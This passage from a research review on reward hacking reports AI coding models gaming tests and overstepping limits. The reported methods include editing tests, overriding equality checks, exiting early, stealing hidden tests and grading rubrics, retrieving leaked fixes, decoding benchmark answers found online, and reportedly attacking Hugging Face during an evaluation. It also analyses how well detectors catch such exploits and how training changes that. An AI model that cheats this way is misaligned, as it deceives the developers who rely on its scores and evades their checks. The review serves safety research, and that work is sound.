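| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Dependence on leaked fixes grew with each version in the Claude family, but not from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, scored well below Opus 4.8 but lost more points on a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro (20.7 against 14.1). Greater capability may raise the rate of cheating within some families, but these results don't establish a general rule.

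### How many kinds of exploit they can carry out

*ImpossibleBench* also shows why range matters more than frequency to a fixed detector. Zhong and colleagues had a language model sort the successful cheats on contradictory tests into four kinds:

- editing the tests
- changing how objects compare, so that a wrong answer counts as equal to the right one
- recording extra information, such as the number of calls, so that the same input can produce different answers
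- recognising a particular test and returning what it expects.

GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four kinds of cheating in more than 14% of their cheats, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 cheated at similar rates on these tasks (54% and 50%). But if each cheat counts as only one kind, a detector that catches every edited test and nothing else would catch more than 79% of the Claude models' cheats and less than 58% of GPT-5's.

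Greater capability alone does not explain the wider range, however. The more capable Claude models relied on the same main method as Sonnet 3.7, so methods differed more between developers than between generations. Making the test files read-only worked particularly well against Opus 4.1, but it did not block the other three methods.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, recorded more elaborate exploits when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Hidden tests are a good way to catch a lookup table only while the policy cannot read them. A policy that can obtain their contents can add those cases to the table, and the tests then miss an exploit they used to catch.

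METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It warns that prompts and task wording can affect cheating rates. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

Rogero cites an earlier METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. It used elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. The same model's score fell by less than a point when Cursor blocked access to existing fixes, so a low rate of one exploit in one environment is a poor guide to what a model can do elsewhere.

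In another case from Rogero's review, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, located the encoded answers online and tried to decode them. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. A weaker model might never complete all these steps, and a detector that checks only for edited tests or early exits would miss them. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

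These cases support the claim that recent models can carry out exploits that older detectors were not built to catch. They are less useful for estimating how common such exploits would be in training, because investigators report striking examples and tasks differ between evaluations.

### How readily training brings exploits out

A model may be able to use an exploit and still rarely try it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each built into its own flawed verifier. The researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mostly on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of the rise in measured hacking came from honest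 but faulty programs that passed the weak tests.

The researchers then fine-tuned four models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. The two models differed much more in how often they used exploits without being asked, which was about 25% of cases for GPT-OSS and below 5% for Qwen. Qwen 3 4B failed to find many kinds of exploit, so some minimum level of skill seems necessary.

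Other models of similar size have learned to hack quickly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on contest problems with an incomplete test suite. A program could exploit three loopholes in the suite by returning an object that equals everything, exiting early, or adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run. Sustained hacking, which they defined as hacking in at least 25% of responses in two consecutive checks, began at about step 164.

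At about step 180, with hacking at 40%, the model was copied and each copy was trained further under a different reward. Three of these rewards closed two loopholes and left one open. Within 60 steps, the policy had moved to whichever loophole remained. Hacks through it made up 49–61% of responses and 85–91% of all hacks. This is clear displacement, but the policy moved to one of three known exploits and did not have to invent a new one.

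Beigi and colleagues trained another copy of the model for 80 steps with a complete test suite supplying the reward, and hacking fell to 3%. When they restored the flawed suite, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The better tests had stopped the hacking without removing the model's ability to do it. When asked about a fixed set of examples, the model could still explain why certain wrong programs would pass, which supports this interpretation.

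That ability could also develop before much cheating was visible. Beigi and colleagues asked models from various points in training whether a wrong program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and why. Some models that hacked in less than 5% of responses scored highly on these questions, and 20 training steps later their hacking rate averaged 37%. Models that already hacked in 15–30% of responses but scored poorly averaged 25% after the same number of steps. A policy can therefore be close to exploiting a gap even when the log shows little cheating, as in Yudkowsky's account.

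This comparison is between one model before and after it had practised hacking, not between weak and strong models. Beigi and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and observed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests. But they changed the reward midway only for the 14-billion-parameter version, so the experiment does not show whether a stronger model switches exploits faster.

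### Honest skill and harder tasks

A stronger policy also solves more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain by cheating. The break-even formula gives the recall a detector needs when the exploit always passes, the false alarm rate is 5% and the penalty is 1.

| Policy and tasks | Honest success rate | Extra test reward from cheating | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker policy, original tasks | 20% | 0.8 | 85% |
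| Stronger policy, original tasks | 90% | 0.1 | 15% |
| Stronger policy, harder tasks | 20% | 0.8 | 85% |

A detector with 50% recall is too weak in the first case and more than adequate in the second. The advantage lasts only while the tasks stay the same. Developers have a reason to change them, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every response passes. Once they introduce tasks that the stronger policy solves only 20% of the time, the required recall rises back to its original level, and the policy may now have a wider range of exploits.

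Thaman tested part of this by making the same kinds of tasks harder without adding new ways to cheat. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, and a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, and from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5. The two Claude increases are too small to be reliable individually, but a rise in every model is unlikely to be due to chance.

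Other evidence is consistent with this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that hacking increased with task difficulty for most of the five models and in most of the environments it tested. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, adds that a policy may try to tamper with its verifier, fail, stop trying and later succeed, and that this may happen most readily when honest work is rarely rewarded.

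METR's results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was also concentrated on difficult tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. It estimated about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks. It does not consider any of these estimates robust.

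Zhong and colleagues found the reverse on their impossible tasks, where models cheated more when the original task had been easier. They suggest that a difficult codebase takes longer to understand, even for an agent that is only looking for a way to cheat. Honest work earned nothing on any of these tasks, so a harder original task could make cheating more difficult but not more attractive. In Thaman's benchmark, by contrast, the available exploits stayed the same while honest work became harder.

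A more skilled model may still cheat on tasks it can solve. Cursor had an auditing model read 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The pass rate was 87.1%, so the model retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks. When Cursor closed the leaks that allowed this, the pass rate fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%. If the model's other successes were unaffected, it solved about three quarters of those tasks without the leaks. Greater skill had made retrieval less useful to the model, but it still retrieved fixes often.

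A penalty during training could change this, because even a small one would make retrieval the worse choice on tasks that the policy can reliably solve. The benchmark tested a model that was already trained, and it did not penalize retrieval.

### The missing experiment

None of these benchmarks trains a policy against a detector. A direct test would train policies of several strengths against the same detector in the same environments and measure how the detector's coverage changes for each. No published experiment appears to do this.

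*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether stronger models find more ways around a detector. The study trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak language model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models checked its decisions but never affected the reward.

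The researchers measured how often all three stronger models rejected the credit a policy had just begun to earn on a criterion. The share started near 39% for every size of policy and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. Larger policies gave better answers, but exploitation grew at a similar pace across sizes. With a stronger verifier, tested only on the smallest policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not trend upwards. In this experiment, the quality of the verifier mattered more than the size of the policy.

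That result counts against the idea that every increase in capability speeds up exploitation. But the largest policy was less than five times the size of the smallest, and all three were far weaker than the models that METR and Cursor tested. The experiment also had no separate detector or penalty, so nothing in training pushed the policies to abandon an exploit that worked. Beigi and colleagues did close off working exploits, but for only one model size.

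A fuller experiment would compare several sizes of model from one family, with unpenalised control runs, and use independent labels to track the detector's recall. For each size, researchers would also record the kinds of exploit and the step at which an unflagged exploit became common.

Each policy should train once on a shared set of tasks and once on tasks chosen so that every policy starts with the same honest success rate. On the shared tasks, a stronger policy may cheat less because it has less to gain, which could hide a greater ability to evade the detector. If the detector's coverage falls faster for stronger policies when starting success rates are matched, that would be direct evidence that capability helps policies find exploits the detector misses.
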